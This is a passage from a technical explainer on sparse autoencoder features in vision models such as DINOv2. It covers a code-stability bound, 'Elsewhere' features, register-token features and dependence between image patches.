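(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖².

If two codes z and z′ in the same dictionary D both reconstruct a vector with squared error at most ε, then D(z − z′) has length at most 2√ε. When δ < 1, the codes therefore differ by at most 2√(ε/(1 − δ)), so they are equal if both reconstructions are perfect.

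The full theorem also covers two runs with different dictionaries. It requires the strengths of active features to vary enough and features to appear in diverse combinations, so no two features may always occur together. The uniqueness theorem for learned dictionaries has a similar requirement.

The differences between runs go to zero as the reconstruction error does, but in practice the error is large. Nelson and colleagues scaled the DINOv2 vectors to length 1, and the version with the penalty on overlapping directions had an average squared error of 0.237. Even with δ = 0, the simple bound above is then 0.97, almost the length of the vector. The theorem gives conditions that would make the codes stable, but it does not guarantee stability at this level of error.

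### Features that depend on something elsewhere

The encoder uses only the vector at its own position, so it doesn't change the footprint of the layer it is applied to. In an early layer of InceptionV1, a feature depends on a limited window of pixels. In DINOv2, attention has combined information from all over the image, so a feature active at one patch can depend on any other patch.

Fel and colleagues found features that they call "Elsewhere" concepts. For several ImageNet classes, one of the three features that contributed most to the classification was active across much of the image but not on the object. When the team masked the rabbit in a picture, such a feature disappeared, although the background pixels had not changed. The feature therefore depends on the rabbit, even though a heatmap of its activations would suggest that the classifier relies on the background. The paper illustrates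 this with rabbits, foxes and cats. Masking is stronger evidence than the heatmaps alone because it changes the image directly.

Hundreds of other features were active only on DINOv2's register tokens, four extra vectors that have no position in the image. The ones the team inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur. Three more features were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

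Even if the footprints were small and disjoint, coding positions separately would not make their contents statistically independent. The reconstruction loss is an average over single vectors, and Gorton shuffled the vectors before training. Suppose a "sky" feature is active at each of two positions in half the images. The two activations could always occur together, or they could be independent. Both cases can produce the same collection of single vectors, and therefore the same loss and the same best autoencoder. So training doesn't require the positions to be independent, and we can't tell from the result whether they are.

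In DINOv2, the patches of an image clearly aren't independent. Fel and colleagues found that the patch vectors of a single image vary smoothly and along only a few directions, even after they removed the information about position. Mixtures of ten reference vectors, chosen separately for each image, could reconstruct the patch vectors about as well as the autoencoder's 32,000 features. They propose that each patch vector is a sum of such mixtures rather than a sparse sum of independent directions, but they consider the evidence preliminary.

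This dependence matters when someone counts activations. In convolutional sparse coding, one nonzero entry can generate a pattern covering many positions, but an autoencoder that codes each position separately has to represent the pattern again at each one. If a rabbit covers 40 patches, a "rabbit" feature may be active 40 times, but those activations are not 40 independent pieces of evidence for a rabbit.
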